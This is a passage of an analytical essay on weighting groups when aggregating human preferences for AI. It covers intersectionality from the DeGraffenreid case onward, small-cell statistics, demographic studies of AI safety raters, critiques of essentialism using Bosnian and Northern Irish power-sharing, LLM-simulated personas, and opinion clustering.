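A Māori woman in her twenties belongs to a people, a gender and a generation, and a developer who gives groups equal votes could give a vote to all three. The formulas for group weights don't cover this case, because they assume each person belongs to exactly one group. Suppose a population of 1,000 includes 500 women, 500 men and an ethnic minority of 100, and each of these three groups gets a third of the total weight. Members of the minority get weight through both their gender and their ethnicity, so each counts six times as much as someone outside the minority.

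A developer can avoid the overlap by grouping people according to their full combination of attributes. Each person then belongs to only one group, called an intersectional cell, such as young Māori women. Cells can also reveal harms that don't show up in broader groups, as in a lawsuit against General Motors in the 1970s.

### Black women at General Motors

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality to describe how racism and sexism combine. She begins with a case that five Black women brought against General Motors and their union. When the company cut jobs at its St. Louis plant, it laid off the most recently hired workers first. The women alleged that this rule prolonged the effects of the company's earlier failure to hire Black women.

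The figures come from the Eighth Circuit's appeal decision in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for production jobs in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 it cut its workforce of 8,561 by about a quarter, and the janitor was the only Black woman who kept her job.

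The trial court considered sex and race separately. General Motors had employed white women for years, so the judge concluded that the seniority rule did not prolong any past exclusion of women. He thought the race claim belonged with another lawsuit against the company. A count of Black workers would have included Black men, whom the restrictions on women didn't affect. In his view, the plaintiffs could sue for "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both." The appeals court did not fully accept his reasoning, but it upheld part of the result because the Supreme Court had just issued two rulings that protected seniority systems.

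Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from one street, or from several at once, can hit someone standing in the middle. A Black woman may face the same discrimination as white women, the same discrimination as Black men, both together, or something that neither group experiences.

### Four cells with the same averages

A small example shows how badly separate checks can fail. Take two genders and two ethnic groups, P and Q, with the same number of people in each of the four cells. The figures are each cell's average utility from an AI:

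| | Group P | Group Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Men | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Half the people are at 0.3, but a developer who compares women with men, and then P with Q, finds equality. Being a woman is an advantage in P and a disadvantage in Q, and these effects cancel out in each group's average.

A second AI might instead give everybody 0.5. If the groups are the two genders and the two ethnic groups, a worst-group objective ranks the first AI higher, by 0.6 to 0.5. If the groups are the four cells, it ranks the second higher, by 0.5 to 0.3. But giving the four cells equal votes doesn't help the people at 0.3. The cells are the same size, so this is the same as giving each person an equal vote, and the first AI still scores higher, by 0.6 to 0.5. The people at 0.3 benefit only if the developer also gives priority to whoever is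 worse off.

Crenshaw's argument doesn't require every combination of attributes to have the same total weight. She wanted courts to recognise what had happened to Black women and give them a remedy, and she favoured starting challenges to discrimination with the most disadvantaged workers.

### Why not keep splitting?

The judge in the General Motors case worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Other courts shared the concern. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal court in Washington accepted that Black women could bring a combined claim but refused to let plaintiffs combine more than two attributes.

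This was a poor reason to ignore what had happened in St. Louis, but the number of cells is a problem for anyone who wants to give each one a vote. Two genders, five ethnic categories, four age bands and three levels of education make 120 cells. With 1,200 participants, the average cell has ten people, and its approval rate has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Adding five categories of religion would leave an average of two people per cell.

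Real cells also vary widely in size. If each cell has the same total weight, the only member of one cell counts 60 times as much as each member of a cell of 60. Belonging to small categories on several attributes multiplies a person's weight. Suppose an ethnic category contains 5 percent of the population, an age band 15 percent and an education level 20 percent, and these attributes are unrelated. Equal votes for the five ethnic categories would give a member of that category 4 times the average person's weight. Equal votes for all 120 cells would give someone in all three about 11 times the average weight, even if that person were a young surgeon from a prosperous minority.

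Unequal weights make the overall result less reliable too. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for effective sample size, which also gave the earlier figure of 720 for a reweighted version of OpenAI's exercise, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is participant $i$'s weight. If all the weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of participants. The more they differ, the smaller it gets, because a few people's answers have a large effect on the total. Suppose the 1,200 participants fall into cells like this:

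| Size of cell | Number of cells | Participants | Share of weight, counting cells equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 8% |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 42% |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 17% |

The 100 people in the smallest cells have half the total weight. The effective sample size is about 320, so the margin of error for an overall approval rate rises from about 3 points to 5.5.

Splitting can also separate people who have the same complaint. In *Payne v. Travenol*, another case that Crenshaw discusses, two Black women sued a pharmaceutical company on behalf of all its Black employees. The court thought their interests might conflict with those of Black men and let them represent only Black women. It found extensive racial discrimination at the plant but awarded back pay only to the women. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman could not represent all women or all Black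 workers, so she had to prove discrimination from figures on Black women alone. Those numbers were so small that promoting two more Black women to supervisor would have closed the gap.

### Borrowing strength across cells

Statisticians have a partial solution to the problem of small cells. A multilevel model estimates all the cells together and pulls each one towards what the rest of the data predict. In its simplest form, the estimate for cell $c$ is

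$$\hat u_c = \lambda_c\, \bar u_c + (1-\lambda_c)\, m_c, \qquad \lambda_c = \frac{n_c}{n_c + \sigma^2/\omega^2}$$

Here $\bar u_c$ is the average answer of the cell's $n_c$ participants, and $m_c$ is a prediction that adds up the separate effects of gender, ethnicity, age and education. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much people within a cell differ, and $\omega^2$ measures how far true cell averages tend to be from the predictions. The model estimates both from the data.

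For yes-or-no answers, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.25. If cells typically differ from their predictions by 0.1, then $\omega^2$ is 0.01 and the ratio $\sigma^2/\omega^2$ is 25. A cell of 60 people then gets 71 percent of its estimate from its own members, a cell of ten gets 29 percent, and a cell of one gets 4 percent. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, because the small cells rely on information from the others.

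Pulling a small subgroup's average toward a model's prediction makes estimates more accurate on average, but it works least well for the kind of subgroup Crenshaw was concerned about, whose situation can't be predicted from its members' separate groups. Suppose ten people in a subgroup average 0.3, the model predicts 0.6, and the prediction gets 70% of the weight. Their estimate is then 0.51. If their situation really is that unusual, the estimate hides most of the difference. A developer who sees such a gap should recruit more people from the subgroup before deciding that it was chance.

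Pollsters who use these models usually then weight each cell by its share of the population, a method called multilevel regression and poststratification. The cells help estimate people's views, but the final result still counts each person equally.

### Evidence from safety ratings

Several studies have looked for differences between cells by asking people to judge whether an AI's behaviour is safe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) aimed to spread raters evenly across 12 cells, made by crossing three age bands with four ethnic categories. They recruited 123 Americans to rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, and removed 19 raters for poor work. Of the remaining 104, 13 were multiracial and fell outside the design, which left fewer than eight people per cell on average. Everyone rated every conversation, so the dataset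 is large, but 350 judgments from one person don't reveal much about others in the same cell.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed. Seventy percent of Black raters in the American group called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of white raters.

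The study's multilevel model gave each rater and each conversation a separate baseline, so that one very strict rater wouldn't make a whole group look strict. It then estimated the effect of ethnicity in combination with gender, age and education. With the other attributes held constant, ethnicity alone made little clear difference. But South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were 53.5 percent less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe. A single category for Asian women would have combined these opposite tendencies. Because the model had no separate term for country, the South Asian result may partly reflect differences between India and the United States.

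Indigenous raters responded especially strongly to severe content. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20 percent when experts considered it benign to 53 percent when experts considered it extreme, compared with an 11-point rise for white raters. Homan and colleagues also estimate that Indigenous raters with no education beyond high school were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content. However, the range of plausible values runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and the whole study had only ten Indigenous raters. Adding the combinations barely improved the model's predictions overall, raising the share of variation that its predictors explained from 28.1 to 29.7 percent.

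In a later study with larger cells, *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people in 30 cells of gender, age and ethnicity to judge AI-generated images. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a figure above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The figure was 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27 and 1.30 for Black raters aged 28 to 43, but only 0.83 for East Asian raters aged 44 and over. Of the 31 combinations of two attributes, only those two groups of Black raters clearly stood out after a correction for the number of tests. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that finer groups are more cohesive, but that is true of only some groups. Where the figure is below 1, a group's vote would not represent a shared outlook.

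Even where combinations of traits matter, they leave most disagreement unexplained. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3 percent of the variation in their ratings, and adding combinations of traits raised this to 6.9 percent. Much of the variation came from differences between the prompts, which no fact about the raters could explain. The model with combinations also used 24 predictors to describe only 100 people, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

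In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed existing datasets of harmful language. In the two that they analysed in full, no characteristic of the raters had a reliable effect on its own once the model gave each rater a separate baseline. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets, which didn't use separate baselines, had found such effects. Some combinations did matter. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older raters' judgments more than younger raters'. But the patterns varied considerably between datasets, so a developer can't assume that the combinations that matter in one study will also matter for another task.

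Scores from different cells are also hard to compare. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, point out that people who see the same level of harm can give it different scores, since some use only the ends of a scale and others stay near the middle. If one cell gives an answer 4 out of 5 for harm and another gives it 3, the first may be more worried or may just use higher numbers. A rule that favours the worst-off cell would treat both cases the same way.

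### Minorities inside a group

No matter how finely a developer divides people into groups, members of the same group will still disagree. People whose interests or views differ from those that prevail in their group are an internal minority, and group votes can leave them worse off than they would be without them.

In the example with groups of 800, 150 and 50, suppose that 30 members of the smallest group, C, want an AI to present their religion's rules on marriage as settled, and 20 want it to mention that members disagree. If each person counts equally, the 20 have 2 percent of the total weight. If each group counts equally and C's answers are averaged, they have about 13 percent. But if a spokesman casts C's vote for the majority view, a third of the total weight, including the 20's share, goes to the position they oppose.

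Training methods can have a similar effect even when no spokesman represents the group. MaxMin-RLHF learns one reward model for each group, so a dissenting fifth of a group is in the same position as a dissenting fifth of the population in ordinary RLHF. The method protects them only if its clustering step happens to put them in their own group.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made the best-known case for worrying about internal minorities in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997). She argued that many cultures give men control over women, and that men exercise much of this control at home, where defenders of group rights rarely look. In the 1980s, France quietly allowed immigrant men to bring more than one wife into the country. When reporters interviewed the wives, many said polygamy was barely tolerable in their countries of origin and unbearable in France. Okin concluded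 that negotiations over group rights must include a group's less powerful members, particularly young women, since older women sometimes help enforce the rules.

Okin's critics objected mainly to how she described minority cultures. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri accused her of judging other women's religions from outside and confusing religion with local custom. The political theorist Bonnie Honig argued that practices such as veiling can have several meanings, and that some women use them to move more freely in public. Kymlicka shared Okin's concern but thought it counted only against restrictions that groups place on their own members. These replies make it harder to assume that women in a minority want what Western feminists want, but they don't justify assuming that the women agree with their group's leaders, and both are reasons to ask the women themselves.

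Kukathas would rely on the freedom to leave. Leslie Green, a philosopher of law, had already argued in *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994) that this freedom isn't enough. People usually don't choose the religion or ethnicity they grow up in, and leaving can mean losing their family and friends. Green thinks that if a minority deserves rights against the majority, its dissenters deserve rights against the group, because they are vulnerable both as members of a minority and as a minority within it. Okin later added that girls often have less chance to leave than boys, because they get less schooling and marry younger.

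One group, one vote would add another disadvantage to leaving a group. If a dissenter in C stops identifying with the group and the developer counts her in A instead, her weight falls from 6.67 times the average to 0.42 times. Under one person, one vote, her weight stays the same however she identifies.

### Three views of categories

Theorists of intersectionality disagree about whether a finer list of groups would solve this problem. In *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (2005), the sociologist Leslie McCall distinguishes three approaches to categories, and a developer would act differently under each.

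In her own approach, which she calls intercategorical, McCall provisionally accepts familiar categories to measure inequality between them. In earlier research, she found that American cities with a fairly small wage gap between men and women could still have large gaps by class or race. This approach is the closest to the 120 cells, but McCall uses the categories to find out where the gaps are, and the gaps may be small or vary from place to place. Giving every cell an equal vote would fix the importance of each category before anyone had measured it.

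Intracategorical research instead studies one neglected group in depth, often through interviews or life histories. Crenshaw did this with Black women's lawsuits. A developer using this approach might interview twenty deaf migrants about how a chatbot fails them, rather than recruit ten people for every combination of disability and migration status. Twenty people can reveal a serious problem, though they are too few to estimate reliably how common it is.

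People who take the anticategorical approach reject fixed categories because they think social life is too complex and changeable for them. They also think categories help produce inequality, an objection that applies as much to 120 cells as to two genders. A developer who agreed would have no cells to give votes to and would have to look for badly served people another way, such as by starting from individual complaints.

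## Are group categories too arbitrary to carry votes?

To give groups equal votes, someone has to list the groups and decide who belongs to each. Critics object that the boundaries are arbitrary, that people move between categories, that categories imply a shared outlook among their members (essentialism), and that official use of the categories strengthens divisions that might otherwise fade. Most replies address only one of these four objections.

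### Where to draw the line

Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious admissions at most American universities, Chief Justice John Roberts called the universities' racial categories imprecise. "Asian" covered both South and East Asian students, so a university could admit few students from one group and make up the number with the other. "Hispanic" had no settled meaning. When a justice asked how the University of North Carolina classified applicants from the Middle East, its lawyer didn't know. Justice Neil Gorsuch traced the categories to federal officials who adopted them for record-keeping in the 1970s and who themselves warned that the categories were not scientific.

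Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the federal government uses similar categories for many purposes, including the census. Imprecise categories may be good enough for statistics, but when each group gets an equal vote, the boundaries determine how much influence people have. Suppose a company gives white, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans one vote per group. Asian Americans get a quarter of the total vote. If the company splits "Asian" into East and South Asian, they get two fifths, although nobody's views have changed. If each person gets one vote instead, redrawing the categories doesn't change anyone's weight.

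The list of groups can also depend on politics. Stewart and colleagues report that the Orang Asli, an indigenous group in Malaysia, developed out of at least eighteen separate identities to help people mobilise, first against the British and later for their rights in independent Malaysia. If each group had one vote, combining into a single group would have reduced their votes from at least eighteen to one.

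A category with arbitrary origins can still be important. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, imagines in *Identity and Violence* (2006) that a bureaucratic failure makes size 8 shoes very hard to find. People who wear that size had little in common before, but now they share a problem and a reason to act together. Similarly, if landlords turn away people they regard as Black, that category matters to those people even if it is badly defined. This is a good reason to keep track of the category for as long as landlords use it, but it doesn't determine how many votes the category should have.

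### People who cross the line

Many people report their group membership differently depending on who is asking. In a survey of Roma people in Eastern Europe that Stewart and colleagues cite, 90.8 percent said they felt Roma, but only 47.9 percent said they had declared it in the census.

This gap would affect both ways of counting. A developer who used census figures to weight a sample by population would give Roma people little more than half the weight they should have. If each group had one vote, the undercount would not change the Roma total. But if the developer admitted only people who had declared themselves Roma, each of them would have about 1.9 times the weight they would have if everyone who felt Roma had declared it. The group's vote would then express the views of people willing to tell the state that they are Roma, and they may be less afraid of discrimination than the rest.

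In Guatemala, someone born indigenous can become Ladino (non-indigenous). More than a quarter of the people who called themselves indigenous in the 1994 census didn't speak an indigenous language, so a language test would produce a different group from self-declaration. Identities also lose importance over time. England's Angles, Saxons and Normans were once political rivals, and a permanent list of groups from that time would still give each of them a vote.

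Stewart and colleagues argue that such groups are still worth measuring. The differences between them matter to people even though they are fluid and socially constructed, and researchers have to start with some categories to find out which ones matter. Stewart and colleagues recommend trying several definitions to see whether the results change. In Guatemala, indigenous people rank lowest on nearly every measure, whichever definition researchers use.

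That is a good defence of measuring inequality between groups, because the conclusion holds when the definition changes, but it works less well for giving each group a vote. If a developer switches from self-declaration to a language test, the income gap may stay much the same, but more than a quarter of the people who shared the indigenous vote are excluded from it.

### Imputing a shared outlook

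In *What's Wrong with Essentialism?* (2010), the political theorist Anne Phillips distinguishes several practices called essentialism. One is attributing a characteristic to everyone in a category, and another is treating something that society has produced as natural. People also essentialise when they speak of a category as if it were a single actor with one will, or when they refuse to count anyone who lacks the supposed characteristics as a real member. Phillips thinks essentialism is often a matter of degree, since nobody can avoid generalising altogether.

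What a developer assumes about a group depends on how its vote is cast and why groups get equal votes. A developer who averages the members' own answers isn't attributing anything to them. A developer who lets a spokesman cast the vote is treating the category as a single actor. A developer who gives every group the same weight because each has its own perspective is assuming that the members of each group share one.

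In *Ethnicity without groups*, the sociologist Rogers Brubaker uses "groupism" to mean the tendency to treat ethnic groups, nations and races as internally uniform and clearly bounded, with interests and a will of their own. He distinguishes a category, which is only a set of people who fit a label, from a group, whose members recognise one another, feel solidarity and can act together. In his view, most standard American racial categories are not groups, though African Americans are a partial exception.

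Brubaker did field research in the 1990s in Cluj, a Romanian city with a large Hungarian minority. Politicians there fought long and bitterly over nationality, but he found that solidarity along national lines was generally low among ordinary residents, though it fluctuated. He argues that organisations such as parties, churches and militias carry on most ethnic conflicts, and that nobody should take their leaders' word for what the people they claim to represent want. He still thinks race and ethnicity are powerful, and that they can shape lives through classification, habit and law even where no united group exists.

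Young's work has also been criticised as essentialist. In 1990 she defined social groups partly by their shared culture or way of life. *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups*, a 2020 article, argues that her approach creates arbitrary and inconsistent categories and essentialises some groups. It argues instead for the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's theory that people form a group when they jointly commit to something and can therefore speak of what "we" are doing. Two people who agree to go for a walk together are a group in this sense, but the left-handed people in a city are not.

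Gilbert's test gives clearer boundaries but leaves out many of the people Young worried about, such as tenants whom landlords reject because of their race. These tenants share a disadvantage but have not jointly committed to anything.

Young had already moved away from defining groups by shared identity. In *Gender as Seriality* (1994), she borrowed Jean-Paul Sartre's example of people waiting for a bus. The bus, its route and its timetable put them all in the same situation, but they needn't know one another or agree about anything. She suggested that the rules and expectations all women face connect them in a similar way. In this account, a group is a position in a social structure, and its members can have any identity or opinion.

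The political theorist Michaele Ferguson, in *Justice and the politics of identity*, concludes from Young's work that representing marginalised identities won't end structural injustice, and that what matters is how some positions come to carry advantages and others disadvantages. Young continued to defend some group representation in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), because she thought people in similar positions tend to start from similar questions and experiences, even when they reach different conclusions.

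This convincingly answers the charge of essentialism, but it weakens the case for group votes. If people share a position but disagree about what to do, an average of their preferences isn't a view they hold in common.

### When official use hardens a division

Brubaker argues that treating a category as a solid group is also a political strategy. Leaders invoke a group in the hope of bringing it into existence. In 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army, then small and badly equipped, stepped up its attacks on Serb policemen to provoke reprisals. The reprisals fell mostly on civilians and greatly increased solidarity among Albanians and among Serbs. The two sides had been in conflict before, but the violence produced much of this solidarity.

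Official treatment can have a similar effect. Stewart and colleagues quote the political scientist Ted Gurr's observation that people become more conscious of their common bonds when others deny them something, or favour them, as a group. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, in *Rethinking Recognition* (2000), calls a related problem reification. She argues that demanding political recognition for a group's identity pressures members to conform to a simplified version of it and hides struggles within the group over who gets to define it. Fraser would ask instead whether institutions prevent some people from taking part in social life as equals. Depending on the case, the remedy may be to acknowledge a difference or to stop paying attention to it.

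Bosnia and Northern Ireland both have constitutional arrangements that distribute power by category. Bosnia's constitution, part of the 1995 peace agreement, names three "constituent peoples": Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Each has one member of the three-person presidency and five of the fifteen seats in the House of Peoples, the upper chamber of parliament. In the 2013 census, Bosniaks were about 50 percent of the population, Serbs 31 percent and Croats 15 percent. Because each group has five seats, a Croat has more than three times the weight of a Bosniak. Everyone else belongs to the "Others", who can't stand for either body.

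Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged their exclusion, and in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) the European Court of Human Rights ruled it discriminatory. The Court accepted that the rules had helped to end a brutal war, but not that Bosnia still needed to exclude the Others completely. In 2014 it also ruled in favour of Azra Zornić, who refused to declare any affiliation except her citizenship.

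Slaven Kovačević then complained as a voter. He could vote only for the Bosniak or the Croat member of the presidency because of where he lived, and he said the candidates he preferred couldn't stand because they didn't have the right combination of ethnicity and residence. A chamber of the Court ruled for him in 2023, but its Grand Chamber declared his application inadmissible in June 2025. That left the earlier rulings about candidates in place and the question about voters undecided. By then Bosnia had gone more than fifteen years without changing its constitution to comply with *Sejdić and Finci*.

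In Northern Ireland, members of the Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or Other. A measure that needs cross-community support passes if it wins a majority of all members voting, including a majority in each of the unionist and nationalist blocs. It also passes with 60 percent of all members voting, including at least 40 percent of each bloc. The votes of Others count only towards the overall total.

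The 2022 election returned 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 Others. If they all vote, a measure backed by every nationalist and 19 unionists passes with 54 votes, even if all the Others oppose it. But a measure backed by every nationalist, every Other and 14 unionists fails with 67 votes, because 14 is less than 40 percent of the unionists.

These rules also give members a reason to change category. In November 2001 about 70 percent of the Assembly voted to re-elect David Trimble as first minister, but he fell just short of a majority among unionists. Three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither bloc, then redesignated themselves as unionists for a second vote, and he won. A later law stopped members from changing designation during a term unless they also changed party.

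It is hard to say how much these systems hardened the divisions, because both followed years of violence along the same lines. In Northern Ireland, the number of Others grew from 8 of 108 Assembly members in 1998 to 18 of 90 in 2022, so the rules did not stop voters from moving away from the two blocs, though they kept penalising those who did. An AI company with a list of groups would have the same trouble with people who don't fit the list. It could exclude these Others or give them a single vote, which a Roma man, a Jewish woman and someone who refuses to name a group would have to share.

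### How much do demographics explain?

Research on AI provides evidence of how well a category predicts its members' judgments. Researchers often report the share of variance in people's answers that their characteristics explain. This share is 0 percent if knowing those characteristics doesn't help predict an answer, and 100 percent if they determine it completely.

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) calculated this share for ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. It separated the effect of the raters' characteristics from the effect of the text, because some texts strike everyone as more offensive than others. The raters' characteristics explained between 1.4 and 10.6 percent of the variance in nine of the datasets and 0.5 percent in the tenth. For comparison, the paper also analysed how Americans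 voted in the 2012 presidential election, where voters' characteristics explained 72 percent of the variance.

The election figure slightly overstates the role of demographics, because the analysis also included people's attitudes and behaviour, which most of the other datasets lacked. But the contrast suggests that a category's usefulness depends on the question. American politics divides people along lines that pollsters know well, while judgments about whether an email is polite mostly don't follow them.

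Another way to test a category is to see whether it improves predictions about individuals. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 Americans on whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model learned each person's rating habits separately. They then added a component shared by people of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly shuffled people among the groups.

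The model did no better with the real groups than with random ones. For women, it scored 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the shuffled ones, and none of the differences between versions was statistically significant for any group. The ecological fallacy in the paper's title is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The model could already learn from some of each person's own judgments, of which the whole dataset has about 22 per person. The experiment shows that categories add little to those judgments, but leaves open whether they help when the model has no judgments from a person.

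*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also tested predictions for people whose ratings were not in the training data. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans in five tasks, including judging offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Adding people's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for those with other ratings in the training data, though adding an identification number for each person improved them much more. For people with no ratings in the training data, the demographic details made almost no difference.

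The researchers found that the details helped mainly with people who had a unique combination of characteristics, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. The combination identified a single person, and the model had learned that person's habits. There was no consistent gain for people who shared a profile with many others. Intersectional cells can therefore look more informative than they are when each contains only one or two people.

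These studies are about how people judge texts, but two other datasets come closer to what people want from an AI. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) sorted participants' opening messages to chatbots into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and birthplace predicted who raised which topic. Eleven percent of the links it tested were significant at the 1 percent level, compared with the 1 percent expected by chance. For instance, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. But in 84 percent of the small clusters of similar messages, the senders were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be.

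Zhang, Milli and colleagues, the Meta researchers behind the Community Alignment dataset, surveyed 3,000 people in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as a plea for help with public speaking, and chose among four answers to each. Most sets of answers contrasted traditional with secular values, or concern for security with self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the overall pattern was very similar across countries.

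That was surprising, because both contrasts come from the World Values Survey, where they explain large differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect the reason is that their study used everyday requests, while the World Values Survey covers subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. Their main analysis left out the one clear national difference. One of the four answers was always a Llama model's standard reply, which Americans chose 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. Equal votes for countries would probably change little about an AI's advice on public speaking, but this study can't show how they would affect its answers on abortion.

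### Small shares of variance and real differences

Groups can differ on average even when membership explains very little of the variance. Suppose that a share $q$ of the population belongs to a group, that the group's approval rate for some answer differs from everyone else's by $d$, and that the overall approval rate is $p$. Membership then explains this share of the variance:

$$R^2 = \frac{q(1-q)\,d^2}{p(1-p)}$$

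| Group's share of the population | Approval in the group | Approval among everyone else | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 45% | 1% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 4% |
| 5% | 90% | 50% | 3% |

In the first row, guessing a person's side from their group would be right only 55 percent of the time. But the two groups' majorities are on opposite sides, and a survey of a few thousand people would easily detect the difference. The share is small because people within each group disagree far more than the group averages differ.

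Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for a helpful and friendly AI, with other characteristics held constant. About 23 percent of participants asked for this. If half of them were men, this gap would explain about 2 percent of the variance. People with graduate or professional degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. The analysis was exploratory, and the differences might shrink if researchers asked everyone about each quality directly.

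The last row of the table shows why a low overall figure is not a good reason to dismiss a small group. Nine tenths of the group's members agree, which is about as close as real groups come to a shared outlook, but the group is so small that it hardly affects the total variance. A developer has to look at each group's answers separately to find a group like this.

PRISM shows that average differences between groups can affect who benefits from a decision. It simulated letting 100 people choose a favourite model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, the population as a whole seemed to do better than with a representative sample, but people who weren't white did worse. Breaking the results down by group exposed a loss that didn't show in the overall average, even though group labels would be a poor guide to what any one participant wanted.

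Training can also make groups seem more different than they are. Suppose a developer trains a separate model for each group in the first row of the table, and two responses are equally likely before training. At $\beta = 10$, one group's model would give the first response about 88 percent of the time and the other's about 12 percent. Someone comparing the two models might think the groups were almost complete opposites, although 45 percent of one group agree with the majority of the other group.

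### Language models that play members of a group

Researchers may try to fill gaps in the data by asking a language model to answer as a member of a group would. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) tested this approach in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, comparing four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities.

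The researchers identify two problems that follow from how the models learn. Text on the internet seldom records its author's identity, so a model can't easily separate what blind people write from what others write about blind people. Its imitation may therefore resemble an outsider's idea of the group. Training also rewards a model for producing likely answers, which makes the group members it imitates more alike than real ones. Both problems appeared in the experiments, and prompting techniques reduced them but didn't remove them. The researchers add that prompting a model with an identity can itself suggest that identity determines what people think.

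The four models are now old, and other evidence is mixed. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) contrasts two earlier studies. In one, models with detailed backstories gave answers that correlated with those of the matching human groups. In the other, the models' opinions stayed far from the groups' even after researchers steered them. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that personas with detailed demographics and personalities produced much the same preferences as personas with no features. Many of the reasons the models gave read like general guidelines, such as making a design more accessible to non-native speakers.

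If simulated members voted for a group, the charge of essentialism would be almost literally true, because the model's idea of the group would decide its vote. Mistakes about small groups would also have more effect if groups had equal weight. In the earlier example, group C has 5 percent of the people, so a false picture of C would distort a third of the total instead of the 5 percent it would distort if persons counted equally. The developer is also likely to have the fewest real answers from C and to be most tempted to invent some.

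### Do clusters of opinion escape the charges?

A developer can avoid demographic categories by grouping people by their answers, as Polis does. Nobody then has to guess what Roma people or women think, because each cluster consists of people who answered alike. Clusters can also change from one consultation to the next, so they are less likely than officially listed groups to become permanent blocs.

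Their boundaries are still somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on the number of clusters. Suppose 100 participants fall into camps of 60, 30 and 10, and the camps of 30 and 10 are fairly close to each other. If the software looks for two clusters, it merges them. With equal votes for clusters, each participant then has the following weight, where the average person has 1:

| Camp | Two clusters | Three clusters |
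|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 30 people | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 10 people | 1.25 | 3.33 |

A technical setting that few participants would notice nearly triples the weight of the smallest cluster. Giving each cluster an equal vote also gives people an incentive to answer strategically. Someone who can guess which answers are typical of the smallest cluster can gain weight by giving those answers to questions they don't care about.

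The clusters also depend on the questions. A consultation with thirty statements about religion and three about taxes will mostly separate religious from secular participants, while one with the opposite mix will separate them by their views on taxes. When people choose between an AI's answers, the clusters depend on the range of answers offered. Zhang and colleagues had language models write four answers to each everyday request in the usual way. On average, only 15 percent of these sets contained any answer that expressed traditional values. If a developer used sets like these, people who preferred traditional answers would usually have none to choose, so clustering would have little chance of finding them. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that represented diverse values, 60 percent of the sets contained a traditional one.

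Clusters also can't do everything people want group votes to do, because they can miss a problem shared by people whose opinions differ. Suppose that 30 Roma participants all face discrimination from employers but disagree about how an AI should discuss religion, crime and politics. The software would correctly put them in several clusters based on their opinions, but a developer who looked only at the clusters wouldn't learn that the AI ranks all 30 too low when it screens job applications. To find this out, the developer would have to ask participants whether they are Roma and rely on them being willing to say so.

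## Can minorities be protected without fixing groups in advance?

A developer can help the 30 Roma job applicants without a category or cluster that contains them. The AI serves each of them badly, so a rule that gives priority to badly served individuals covers all 30, along with anyone else whom the AI ranks too low.

### Priority for badly served individuals

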